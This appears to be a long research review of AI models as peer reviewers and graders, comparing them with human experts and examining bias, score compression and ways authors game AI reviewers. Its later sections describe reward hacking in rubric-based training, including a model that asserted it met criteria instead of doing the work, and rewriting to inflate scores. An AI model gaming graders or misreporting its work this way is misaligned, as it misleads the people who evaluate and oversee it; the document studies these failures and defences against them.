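The step devoted to significance found 53% of the significance errors, but the final review omitted some of these findings. An auditor who needs a complete list of problems should therefore keep the intermediate reports. No human reviewers took the test, so it does not show whether the system beats people.

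### Grading 2,960 criticisms

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared individual criticisms instead of whole reviews. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours grading criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three models, which could read the supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant it was on a scale from 0 to 2, and whether it had enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

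| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance | Enough evidence | Full marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct ones were more significant on average. Part of that advantage probably comes from the instructions, which limited each model to five criticisms per paper. This led the models to leave out their weaker points, though Kim and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter standard for them. The human reviewers had no limit and made 8.8 criticisms per paper on average, some of them inevitably minor. The best human reviewers still made about twice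 as many criticisms that earned full marks as GPT-5.2 did (544 compared with 259).

The scientists' judgements were also noisy. Two of them independently graded 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time (kappa 0.28), and the low kappa partly reflects how few criticisms were wrong. They agreed on significance only 59.9% of the time (kappa 0.31).

The weakness that the scientists noted most often in the models' reviews, in 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for omitting details needed to reproduce the analysis. One of the scientists replied that the collaboration keeps this material internally at CERN and that nobody expects the authors to publish it. A model grader could make the same mistake with a safety paper whose authors withheld a working attack for good reason.

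In another 37 comments, the scientists objected that a model had reported something as missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper devoted an equation and several lines to the correction. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to models losing information when they work through many long files. An audit that counts "not stated" labels would wrongly record each of these errors as an omission by the authors.

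The scientists also praised the models' checks of statistics (45 comments) and code (28). In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a paper's equations with its code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had run. The expert admitted that they rarely read code because it takes too long.

### Do several models make a panel?

Auditors often combine several models in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. This works less well if the models tend to make the same criticisms. Kim and colleagues compared every criticism in one review of a paper with every criticism in another. About 21% of these pairs made the same criticism when two models wrote the reviews, compared with about 3% when two humans did.

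These percentages exaggerate the contrast because people list more criticisms, which produces many more unmatched pairs. A fairer comparison multiplies each percentage by the average number of criticisms per review. Each model criticism then matched roughly 0.9 criticisms in another model's review (0.21 × 4.2), while each human criticism matched roughly 0.3 in another person's (0.034 × 8.8). By this measure, the models overlapped about three times as much as people did, compared with about six times using the percentages alone.

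There were 65,704 pairs to compare, so the team had GPT-5.4 decide whether two criticisms were the same. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, its recall was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. The team corrected for these error rates with a standard formula that any model-run audit could use:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If the model flags 6% of pairs as the same, the true share is (0.06 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or about 3.3%, so slightly more than half the flags would be wrong. When a label is rare, the corrected share is sensitive to small errors in the specificity estimate. If specificity were 95% instead of 96.8%, the true share would be only 1.2%. When the model flags 21% of pairs, the correction changes almost nothing.

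Combining models can still improve recall, as it did in Litvak's planted-error test. But when several models agree that a paper is sound, that is weaker evidence than when several people agree. Replacing all the human reviewers would also change the advice authors receive. Three models together commented on 83% of the things a human reviewer had criticised, but made the same criticism in only 46% of cases.

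### Two studies from October 2026

Two studies that appeared on the same day seem to reach opposite conclusions. King and Worthington (2026) found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they built. Hamroun (2026) found in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* that four models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews (75.6%) of articles that leading journals had already published.

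| | King and Worthington | Hamroun |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 124 unpublished drafts by university faculty | 200 published articles from 20 science and medical journals |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.8 | Two proprietary and two open-weight models |
| Task | Help the author improve the draft | Review the article and recommend a decision |
| Main measures | Which of two reviews a judge prefers, ratings, incorrect claims | Harsh recommendations, planted flaws found |
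| Human comparison | 134 paid reviews | The journals' decisions to publish |

The human reviews in the first study came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. Claude reviewed each draft twice, once with the instructions given to the experts and once with a specially written prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and framing. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

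A chart on King and Worthington's project page shows that GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review above the human review in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the area. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in a later check, GPT-5.5 also received the manuscript and preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. King and Worthington also report that the AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviews' rate and no invented sources.

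Using a judge from another company prevents Claude from grading its own work, but the two models may still apply similar standards for what a good review contains. The overlap Kim and colleagues found was between models from different companies. King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test for a preference for AI prose, but rewriting doesn't change which problems a reviewer chose to discuss. An expert who spent two pages on one serious flaw could still lose to a model that commented competently on all seven areas.

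Three former journal editors provided a check that did not depend on a model judge. Each compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing which review was AI-written, and together they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 cases, according to 新浪网's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report. The 30 choices covered only ten papers. Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that editors who haven't read a paper closely can't judge the scientific depth of its reviews.

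Hamroun's four models read the same 200 articles but differed greatly. One recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. This variation in verdicts is the strongest result in the study, and differences in article quality can't explain it. After Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

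The overall rate of 75.6% is harder to interpret. Hamroun treats a harsh recommendation for a published article as a false alarm, but published papers often contain errors, as the GPT-5 checker found in AI research. Human reviewers might also reject many published papers on a second reading. NeurIPS committees rejected about half of the papers that a parallel committee had accepted, although conferences and journals review papers differently. Hamroun would have needed new human reviews of the same articles to know whether the models were harsher than people.

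### How both results can be true

The same model could produce both results. Suppose it finds eight things to improve in every paper it reads. Most of the eight may be useful to an author with an unfinished draft, and a judge will probably prefer the model's review to a shorter one. If the model must also recommend a decision on a polished article, it may mistake the eight points for grounds for major revision. Turner (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, concluding that AI reviews can help improve papers but that an accountable editor should decide what to publish.

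Models also report faults when prompted to look for them. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open-weight models flagged most of the published articles they were given as containing "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B flagged almost every article, and the rate varied much more between models than between journals. A manual check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases, both too complex to settle.

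The choice of model and prompt may explain more of the difference. King and Worthington used a leading model at its highest reasoning setting, while half of Hamroun's models were open-weight. At AAAI, moving from a single prompt to the full system raised detection of planted errors from 43% to 64%. Teo and colleagues credit both the underlying model and the design of their system for its results on planted contradictions. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.4 make 15 criticisms per paper instead of five, the share of the best human criticisms it matched rose from 27% to 42%, with no loss of precision according to a model judge.

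King and Worthington planted no flaws, so they could not measure how often the preferred review missed a draft's worst problem. They also did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. Hamroun did not compare the usefulness of the model's reviews with that of human reviews. A model that misses 40% of planted flaws could still outperform human reviewers who miss 60%. A direct test would give the same flawed papers to models and paid experts, then compare the flaws each found, their recommendations and the authors' revisions.

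Smaller comparisons also conflict. King and Worthington cite two. In one, on 119 *BMJ Open* manuscripts, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, on 40 cardiology manuscripts, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. Li describes a study in which authors preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness, though he concedes that authors may favour reviews that ask for less work. His main concern is that no study has tested AI reviews in ordinary journal reviewing, where authors must answer every comment. A list of 30 minor points makes far more work for them there than it did at AAAI, where they could ignore it.

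### Compressed scores

An audit may need a score for each paper as well as a list of criticisms. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein et al., 2026) compared the scores that GPT-5 Pro and paid experts gave 60 economics and social-science papers on seven percentile scales. The experts worked for The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of working papers. GPT-5 Pro's rankings of overall quality agreed with an expert's at least as well as two experts' rankings agreed with each other.

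However, the model used a narrower range of scores than the experts did. Rank correlation can't detect this. Suppose people give five papers 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95, while a model gives them 62, 66, 70, 74 and 77. The rankings match perfectly, but if an audit fails papers that score below 50, people would fail two papers and the model would fail none. If the model's ranking is reliable, an auditor can correct for this by comparing human and model scores on a sample of papers and adjusting the model's cutoff.

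Compression makes a grader too lenient with weak papers and too harsh with strong ones. This could help reconcile Hamroun's result with the many reports that models are too generous. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found that open-weight models overrated papers by 3 to 5 points and had a correlation of only 0.15 with human reviewers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* also reports inflated scores, and found that models described figures they had not received. Hamroun tested only articles good enough for leading journals, for which a middling verdict such as "major revision" is harsh, though it would be lenient for a hopeless paper.

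### Leniency and the preference for model-written text

Authors now use language models too, so a grader that prefers model-written prose could give their papers higher ratings. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) looked for this preference in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. It used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a model, and classed texts above 15% as model-assisted. The table gives average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025.

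| | Human review | Model-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Model-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Model-assisted reviews gave higher scores to every kind of paper, and an extra 0.38 points to model-assisted ones. This apparent favouritism remained when Sharma and colleagues adjusted for subject area, but disappeared when they adjusted for the quality of the papers.

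Model-assisted reviewers could produce nearly the same figures as those in the table without preferring model-written text. Suppose they add 0.7 points to any weak paper and 0.1 to any strong one, regardless of who wrote it. If 25% of human-written papers are weak, those papers as a group gain an average of 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.25 points. If 90% of model-assisted papers are weak, the average gain for model-assisted papers is 0.64 points.

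The reviewers in this study were people who used models to some extent. When Sharma and colleagues had models write entire reviews, the ratings fell in too narrow a range to separate good papers from bad. Human involvement made the reviews substantially less lenient. This is a reason for auditors to have people check a model grader's scores, particularly for papers near a cutoff.

Fully automated reviewing may also bring back the preference for model-written text. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation in which models reviewed papers, 78% of model-written papers were accepted, compared with 49% of human-written ones. This doesn't prove favouritism, since the model-written papers might have been better. Researchers could test for favouritism by having a model rewrite human papers without changing their content, then checking whether the scores rise. Auditors could run the same test on their own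 grader before publishing scores.

### Grading papers about the grader's developer

Many safety papers test GPT, Claude or Gemini, which auditors often also use as graders. A human reviewer employed by OpenAI would normally declare a conflict of interest before judging a paper on whether GPT deceives its users. None of the studies above tests whether a model grades safety papers differently when the papers are about that model or its developer.

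The nearest evidence concerns other kinds of bias. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* found that author identity had minimal effect on model reviews, but it did not vary which AI system the paper was about. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which models rated their own text higher than other text. King and Worthington guard against this by using a judge from another company, but that would not help with a paper about the judge's developer.

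Researchers could test for a conflict of interest by preparing two versions of each paper that differ only in the name of the model studied. One version reports that a Claude model deceives its users, and the other reports the same results for a GPT model. A Claude grader and a GPT grader then score both versions for soundness. If Claude gives the Claude version 6.2 and the GPT version 6.5, while GPT gives both 6.4, then only Claude has scored the paper that damages its own developer lower, by 0.3 points. The second grader is necessary because the same result may be legitimately more plausible for one model than for the other.

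The combined bias of the two graders is the difference between these two gaps, here 0.3 points. If it varied from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, researchers would need about 200 papers for an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of that size. They should analyse favourable and damaging findings separately, because a grader biased in favour of its developer would raise the score of a paper reporting that Claude is honest and lower the score of one reporting that Claude deceives. These effects could cancel out in an overall average.

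## Raising a model's score without improving the research

Once a model's score affects whether a conference accepts a paper, authors have a reason to write for the model. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model judge's score as a sum of three terms:

score = real quality + grader bias + noise

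Averaging several reviews of a paper reduces noise, the random variation between gradings of the same text. It doesn't reduce bias, the part of the score that comes from features other than quality, such as confident wording. A bias that added the same amount to every paper's score would leave the ranking unchanged, but bias can distort the ranking when some authors adjust these features and others don't.

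In this invented example, paper A is better than paper B. The authors of B then rewrite it to suit the grader.

| | Real quality | Bias | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 6.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 6.2 |
| Paper B, original | 5.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| Paper B, rewritten | 5.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 6.8 |

B trailed by 0.6 points and the rewrite adds 1.2 points of bias, so the ranking reverses. In practice nobody can observe a paper's real quality directly, and a rewrite may improve that quality, so researchers try to keep the research fixed and see whether the score changes. They have done this with general machine-learning and language-processing papers, but not with alignment papers.

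### The same results in new words

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) divided each of more than 500 recent preprints into three zones. An editing agent could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, as long as it added no claims the original paper didn't support. It could rephrase the method and the analysis but had to keep the facts. It could not change the data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results.

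A language model first reviewed each paper three times under ICLR's guidelines. The agent listed the recurring complaints, chose from more than 20 kinds of edit, rewrote the paper and submitted it for three new reviews. It kept the new version only if the reviews had improved, and it could repeat the process for up to eight rounds. An attempt counted as a success if the average score rose by at least one point on a scale from 1 to 10.

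| Reviewer | Score before | Score after | Gain | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 0.91 | 58.4% |
| Average | | | 1.21 | 75.1% |

Noise can't explain gains of this size. Scores from repeated reviews of the same paper had an average standard deviation of 0.28 points or less, so picking the highest of eight three-review averages would add only about 0.2 points. But when a paper had a concrete gap in its experiments, such as a single dataset, its score levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, below the 6 that ICLR's guidelines place just above the acceptance threshold. All three models used as reviewers are also outdated.

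Edits that changed how a reviewer would interpret the paper worked better than polishing. The agent kept the new version in 49% of rounds that included a rewritten comparison with earlier work, but in 28% of rounds that included polished sentences. The agent was also better at winning praise than at removing criticism. Praise increased in 86% of rounds, but criticism became harsher in 32%.

One paper proposed a new measure and tested it on two datasets. The reviewer said two were too few and gave the paper a 3. The agent then described the datasets as "complementary data regimes", among other edits, and the reviewer repeated the phrase when listing the paper's strengths. The new review still mentioned the narrow scope but gave the paper a 6. Its ratings for soundness and contribution also rose, although the team had run no new experiments.

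### Did the content stay the same?

To check whether the rewrites preserved the papers' content, three people compared 30 pairs of original and rewritten papers without knowing which was which. They rated five aspects of each pair from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same). Yang, Sha and colleagues counted a pair as preserved if it earned at least 80% of the possible points, and 20 of the 30 pairs did (95% interval 49% to 81%). The experimental setup averaged 1.93, but the conclusions and main claims averaged 0.97.

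Yang, Sha and colleagues conclude that the scientific content remained unchanged. That conclusion is fair for the data and experiments, which the agent could not edit, but a paper's content also includes its main claims. Some permitted edits went beyond presentation. For example, the agent could delete "direct admissions of experimental insufficiency", which help readers judge the work.

The audit did not record whether the claims had become stronger or weaker. If they had become stronger than the evidence allowed, a good grader would have lowered the score, so the model reviewers' mistake in raising it would be even worse. But the agent could also tone down exaggerated claims, and a paper that improved in this way deserved some of the increase in its score.

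### One rewrite, or ten

A much simpler method also raises scores somewhat. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, gave a model 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, with an AI review of each, and had it rewrite each paper once. They tried all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and each rewrite cost about $0.25.

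The rewrites contained more cautious words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic ones, such as "strong" and "robust". Some also added interpretations that the results did not support, so this experiment did not keep the content entirely fixed either. Baumann and colleagues distinguish such rewriting from hiding instructions for AI reviewers in a paper, which most conferences forbid and punish with rejection.

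*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) found weaker effects in a larger experiment on 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language-processing conferences. An open model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed and edited each paper ten times under one of three sets of instructions. For comparison, it also reviewed the unedited papers repeatedly.

| Instructions to the editor | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
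|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, only new reviews | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| A milder version of Baumann and colleagues' prompt | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Cosmetic edits only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Any edits, including fabricated evidence | 28% | 36% | 36% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic editing, the figure the abstract highlights, but also for 27% of unedited papers. Editing therefore increased the share of papers whose scores rose by only about nine percentage points. It also reduced the share whose scores fell.

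Allowing the model to fabricate evidence helped less than cosmetic editing, because more scores fell. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the invented material may have contradicted the rest of the paper, or that the model's safety training may have made it less likely to invent results. The edits support the second explanation, since the model almost always added to the description of the method even though its instructions allowed more blatant kinds of fabrication. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a reviewer would treat competently faked results. However, the NeurIPS assistant did give full marks to fabricated checklist justifications.

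### Why the gains differ

Yang, Sha and colleagues also tried simpler methods on a subset of their papers, which helps to explain the disagreement.

| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Repeated rewriting of the whole paper with a fixed set of edits | 0.90 | 0.55 |
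| Repeated rewriting, with edits chosen from the reviews and the best version kept | 1.53 | 1.02 |

Their single rewrite gained slightly less than Baumann and colleagues' did, so the two studies roughly agree. The much larger gains came from using the reviews to guide a search. Even a search limited to the abstract had some effect here. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that rewriting the abstract, about 3.5% of a paper's text, can substantially inflate AI reviews.

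Hatzel and colleagues' editor had ten rounds but probably searched less effectively, because it carried its edits forward whether or not the score had improved. The reviews were also a poor guide, since the reviewer changed its score for 55% of the unedited papers. The sample may matter too, since about two thirds of the 984 papers had already been accepted at a conference, whereas Yang, Sha and colleagues chose papers with middling scores and room to improve. To find out which difference matters most, someone would have to run both methods on the same papers with the same reviewer.

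### When does a clearer paper deserve a higher score?

A clearer paper can deserve a higher score because readers can find its evidence more easily. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* acknowledges this and notes that the same kind of edit may clarify one paper and misrepresent another. For instance, a new comparison with earlier work can show fairly what a paper adds or exaggerate its novelty, and a reader can't tell which from the text alone.

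An auditor might separate the cases this way in the invented jailbreak study from the first section. If the team left out its rule for counting a prompt as blocked and later added it, the reporting would be better, and the score for reporting quality should rise. If the team narrowed its abstract from all jailbreaks to role-play prompts on one model, its claims would match the evidence better, and the score for that should rise too. But if the team merely called its 100 role-play prompts "a focused threat model", no score should change.

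A single overall score does not distinguish between these cases. Yang, Sha and colleagues recommend scoring soundness from the methods, experiments and results before judging the writing. The idea is sensible, but they did not test it.

It is hard to measure the bias by comparing existing papers, because stronger papers also tend to have more polished and confident writing. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) therefore has a model rewrite the same paper in opposite styles, such as confident and cautious. If the confident version scores higher, the difference comes from the rhetoric, because both versions report the same results.

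Experts have not yet compared the original and rewritten papers blind. Hatzel and colleagues call for people to review both versions of many papers. If experts also preferred the rewritten versions, some of the 1.21-point gain might be deserved, although good framing can sway experts too. Baumann and colleagues object to automated rewriting even when it improves readability, because it makes papers more alike. In their experiment, the average similarity between papers' abstracts and introductions rose by 6.5%.

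### What stronger optimisation does

A model in training can try far more rewrites than an author can. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model answers questions, a grader scores the answers against a list of criteria, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The studies of this method used medical questions, scientific questions and general instructions, not research papers, but they measure the same failure under much stronger optimization for the score.

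Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a grader. In one run, the grader gave a bonus to any answer that praised itself. In six of eight runs, the total score kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. A model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on a medical benchmark, down from 42.8 before training. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4.

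Models exploited a bias sooner when good answers already tended to have the favoured feature. On general instructions, the model began exploiting a bonus for certain words after 116 training steps. It took 478 steps to exploit a bonus for self-praise, which was less common in good answers than in bad ones. If authors behave similarly, they will first discover biases towards things that good papers do anyway, such as listing their contributions clearly. Those biases would also be hard for an auditor to notice.

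Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied graders with no planted bias. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. The weak grader often gave credit when an answer met only half of a criterion or merely mentioned the right topic.

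With a stronger grader, this share stayed between 15% and 21%, but the answers still got worse in other ways. Judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical questions, while judges without the criteria preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the criteria were partly responsible. About 90% of the criteria's weight was for things an answer contained, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Reporting checklists have a similar imbalance, since most items require a paper to include something. Authors could satisfy many of these items by adding sentences, even if those sentences made the paper less accurate.

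### Quotations and second graders

Requiring a quotation for each point works well against empty claims. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *OPD Before RL* that one of their models had learned to say that it met the criteria instead of meeting them. When asked for a physics derivation, the model wrote that it had presented the derivation and that its answer met the rubric, and the grader gave it full marks.

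The model's average score across 4,096 answers was 0.830 out of 1. The team then regraded the three quarters of answers that contained suspicious phrases, telling the same grader to quote supporting text and ignore bare claims of success. The average fell to 0.422. Removing credit for missing or empty quotations lowered it to 0.404. A model trained by another method rarely made such claims, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

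Requiring quotations would not have prevented the praise for "complementary data regimes", because the phrase was in the paper. An auditor could require the quotation to contain a result, such as a number from a table, rather than the authors' description of it.

Having a second model grade the papers reduces the gains from gaming but doesn't remove them. When Yang, Sha and colleagues had a different model review the rewritten papers, the average gain fell from 1.42 to 0.88 points, and to about 0.57 when the two models came from different companies. The smallest gain was 0.13 points, for papers rewritten for GPT-5-mini and reviewed by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The protection would probably weaken if authors could practise on both graders.

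### Hidden and varied criteria

Keeping the criteria secret offers little protection if authors can get repeated reviews. Yang, Sha and colleagues' agent had access only to the reviewer's reviews and scores, not its instructions. Switching to another conference's criteria didn't help much either. Papers rewritten for ICLR's guidelines gained 1.20 points on its 1–10 scale, about 13% of the range. The same papers gained 12% of the range under NeurIPS's guidelines and 11% under ICML's, although scores on different scales are only roughly comparable.

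Limiting the number of reviews addresses the search for a higher score more directly. In 2026, NeurIPS allowed each paper only one review by Google's tool. Authors could still test revisions on a public model, but any gains would have to carry over to the real grader.

Varying the criteria during model training has a measured effect. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random share of the criteria at each training step, so that meeting any one of them was not certain to earn a reward. They trained against a weaker grader and checked the results with a stronger one. The table shows the average score the stronger grader gave an 8-billion-parameter model late in training.

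| Share of criteria removed | Science score | Medical score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 28.2 |
| About 30% | 56.8 | 29.2 |
| About 50% | 57.4 | 30.1 |

The largest medical gain at any model size was three points. Scores still fell from their peaks in every science run of the 8-billion-parameter model, and a large gap remained between the two graders. Removing 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because the rest no longer covered every aspect of quality. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad also did worse than no intervention. It may have concentrated training on the criteria that were easiest to exploit.

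Removing similar criteria together worked best. If two questions in a codebook cover whether a paper discusses its limitations, the same boilerplate still earns credit when only one of them is dropped. But a model in training loses a reward each time a criterion is absent, while an author can write one paper that appears to satisfy the whole list. Choosing criteria at random would therefore protect an audit only to the extent that satisfying all of them takes effort.

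### Checks that wording can't influence

Checking code and data is a natural defence against faked results, because better wording can't change what a program prints. But these checks can't stop a team from describing real results misleadingly. Also, one failed reproduction by an agent is little reason to lower a paper's score.

Random human audits can deter fabrication, and Navaie's proposals include random checks and a lottery for outside verification. Suppose auditors check 5% of papers and detect 80% of the fabrications in them. An author who fabricates then has a 4% chance of getting caught, so the penalty has to be about 25 times the benefit to deter cheating. A penalty that large is possible for invented data, which can end a career, but not for flattering presentation, which breaks no rule.

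Human audits can still measure how much presentation inflates the scores. Suppose experts score 100 randomly chosen papers each year, and the difference between the model's score and theirs has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. They could then detect a change of about 0.4 points in the average difference from one year to the next. If every author gained 1.21 points by repackaging, the change would be obvious, but if only a third did, it would be barely detectable.

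## Machine checking in the alignment field, and whether it changes research

The Alignment Journal, which publishes work on the scientific foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI systems, plans to use language models at several points in its review process. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, report that it opened to all authors on 22 October 2026 and list three innovations: paid and credited reviewers, published summaries of the reviews, and a workflow assisted by language models.

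### Plans for a small journal

The Alignment Journal's first priority for language models is finding reviewers. Large publishers have databases of thousands of potential reviewers, which a new journal in a young field lacks. Existing software also relies mainly on citations to identify related topics. The journal gives the example of two communities that work on equivalent problems in different terms and never cite each other. Software trained on citations would treat their papers as unrelated, while a language model might recognise the common problem and suggest that each community review the other's work. Bad suggestions do little harm because the editor can ignore them.

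The next priority is desk review, an editor's first look at a paper before it goes to reviewers. A model would look for problems that an editor can confirm from a quoted paragraph or two, such as a mathematical mistake, an unreliable inference or a failure to address a standard counterargument. At first only the editor would see the results. If the system proved accurate, it would return flagged papers to their authors before any editor read them. The authors could resubmit after stating that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems.

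The journal accepts that automatic returns are justified only if the flagged problems are consistently real, significant and the authors' responsibility. Current checkers may not meet that standard. The GPT-5 error checker has a precision of 83.2%, so if papers were returned over a single flag, about one in six returns would be mistaken.

Reviewers would also receive an AI report on the paper, but only after submitting their own, so that the model does not influence their first impressions. This order also lets an editor see what the journal's AI report added. The report might come from Refine, a commercial service that charges $30 to $50 per paper. That is little compared with the roughly $3,000 per paper that the journal considers reasonable to pay reviewers, though the fees would add up if many poor papers arrived.

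One longer-term idea is to give reviewers private comments on their draft reports, which are few enough that editors could check them first. Another is the DOGE protocol of Allen-Zhu and Xu, in which an author and a reviewer each try to convince a model instead of each other. The reasoning is that it is easier to follow a dispute once both sides have set out their arguments than to review a paper from scratch. The journal's organisers expect the protocol to work better for factual disputes than for disagreements about a paper's importance.

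People still make the scholarly decisions. A board of eight senior editors has authority over acceptance and standards, and hears appeals. For each paper, a senior editor usually recruits an action editor to lead the review. A flag from software that detects plagiarism or AI-written text would prompt the editor to look more closely, but would not be grounds for rejection. Under the tentative policy, authors, reviewers and editors may use AI tools but remain responsible for what they write, and reviewers must disclose any use of these tools.

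The journal's size explains much of this plan. With few submissions, editors can check a tool's output by hand and drop the tool if it doesn't work. But the organisers have little money for development and too few users for statistically reliable tests. Alignment research also uses a variety of methods, so integrity checks designed for clinical trials or standard machine-learning benchmarks would not transfer well to a paper on decision theory.

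### What the journal has deployed

| Task | Planned role of the model | Who acts on the output | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding reviewers | Suggest candidates | Editor | Trials with "promising results" |
| Desk review | Flag problems that an editor can check | Editor, and later perhaps the authors | In development |
| Reports for reviewers | Assess the paper after reviewers submit their own reports | Reviewers and editor | Planned |
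| Feedback on draft reviews | Point out vague or mistaken comments | Reviewer | A longer-term idea |

The Alignment Journal has published no figures on how often editors accepted the model's suggested reviewers or whether those reviewers wrote good reviews. Soon after the launch, the journal's website listed four papers under review, with three of the nine reviewer places filled. The site advertises paid reviewing and review summaries, and lets researchers nominate themselves as reviewers. It doesn't mention an AI tool, though editors could still be using one.

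Manual screening may be enough for now. Riedel, one of the two managing editors, points to *Quantum*, a physics journal founded about ten years ago, where editors appear to have kept poor submissions away from reviewers by rejecting them first.

The Alignment Journal will also receive only part of the safety literature. A submission must make a claim that would still matter if a particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The journal normally rejects benchmark papers without review, along with attacks and defences that don't engage with theory. The invented jailbreak filter would not qualify even if its 100 prompts were varied and the team had also tried harmless requests. The journal welcomes rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in leading models, but three of the four papers under review are mainly theoretical and the other is a critical survey. Error checkers have done best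 on mathematics, so they may suit these papers well, but success there would not show that they can judge an experiment on deception.

Governance research is also mostly outside the journal's initial scope. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers, held an online discussion of its possible role in reviewing such work, and its *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) records eight responses.

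### A database, a digest and a checker for posts

Other tools in the field cover more papers with less scrutiny. In 2026 a former quantitative trader new to AI safety built a public database of nearly 4,000 safety papers published since 2020. Claude first found about 350 papers through searches and existing lists. The former trader then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. Claude summarized and tagged each paper, and scored it on novelty, applicability and computing needs.

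The database's maker advises readers not to rely heavily on the scores. The database is meant for finding papers, such as those that use a certain method or contain a certain dataset. A wrong tag does limited harm in such a search because the user will open the paper anyway, but a wrong novelty score could lead a reader to skip a good paper and never discover the mistake.

An auditor could also draw a random sample of alignment papers from the database, which would be quicker than building a new list. But the sample would underrepresent forum posts and reports that are not on arXiv. It would also miss work by outsiders who cite few of the original 350 papers, and these outsiders may have the least access to expert criticism.

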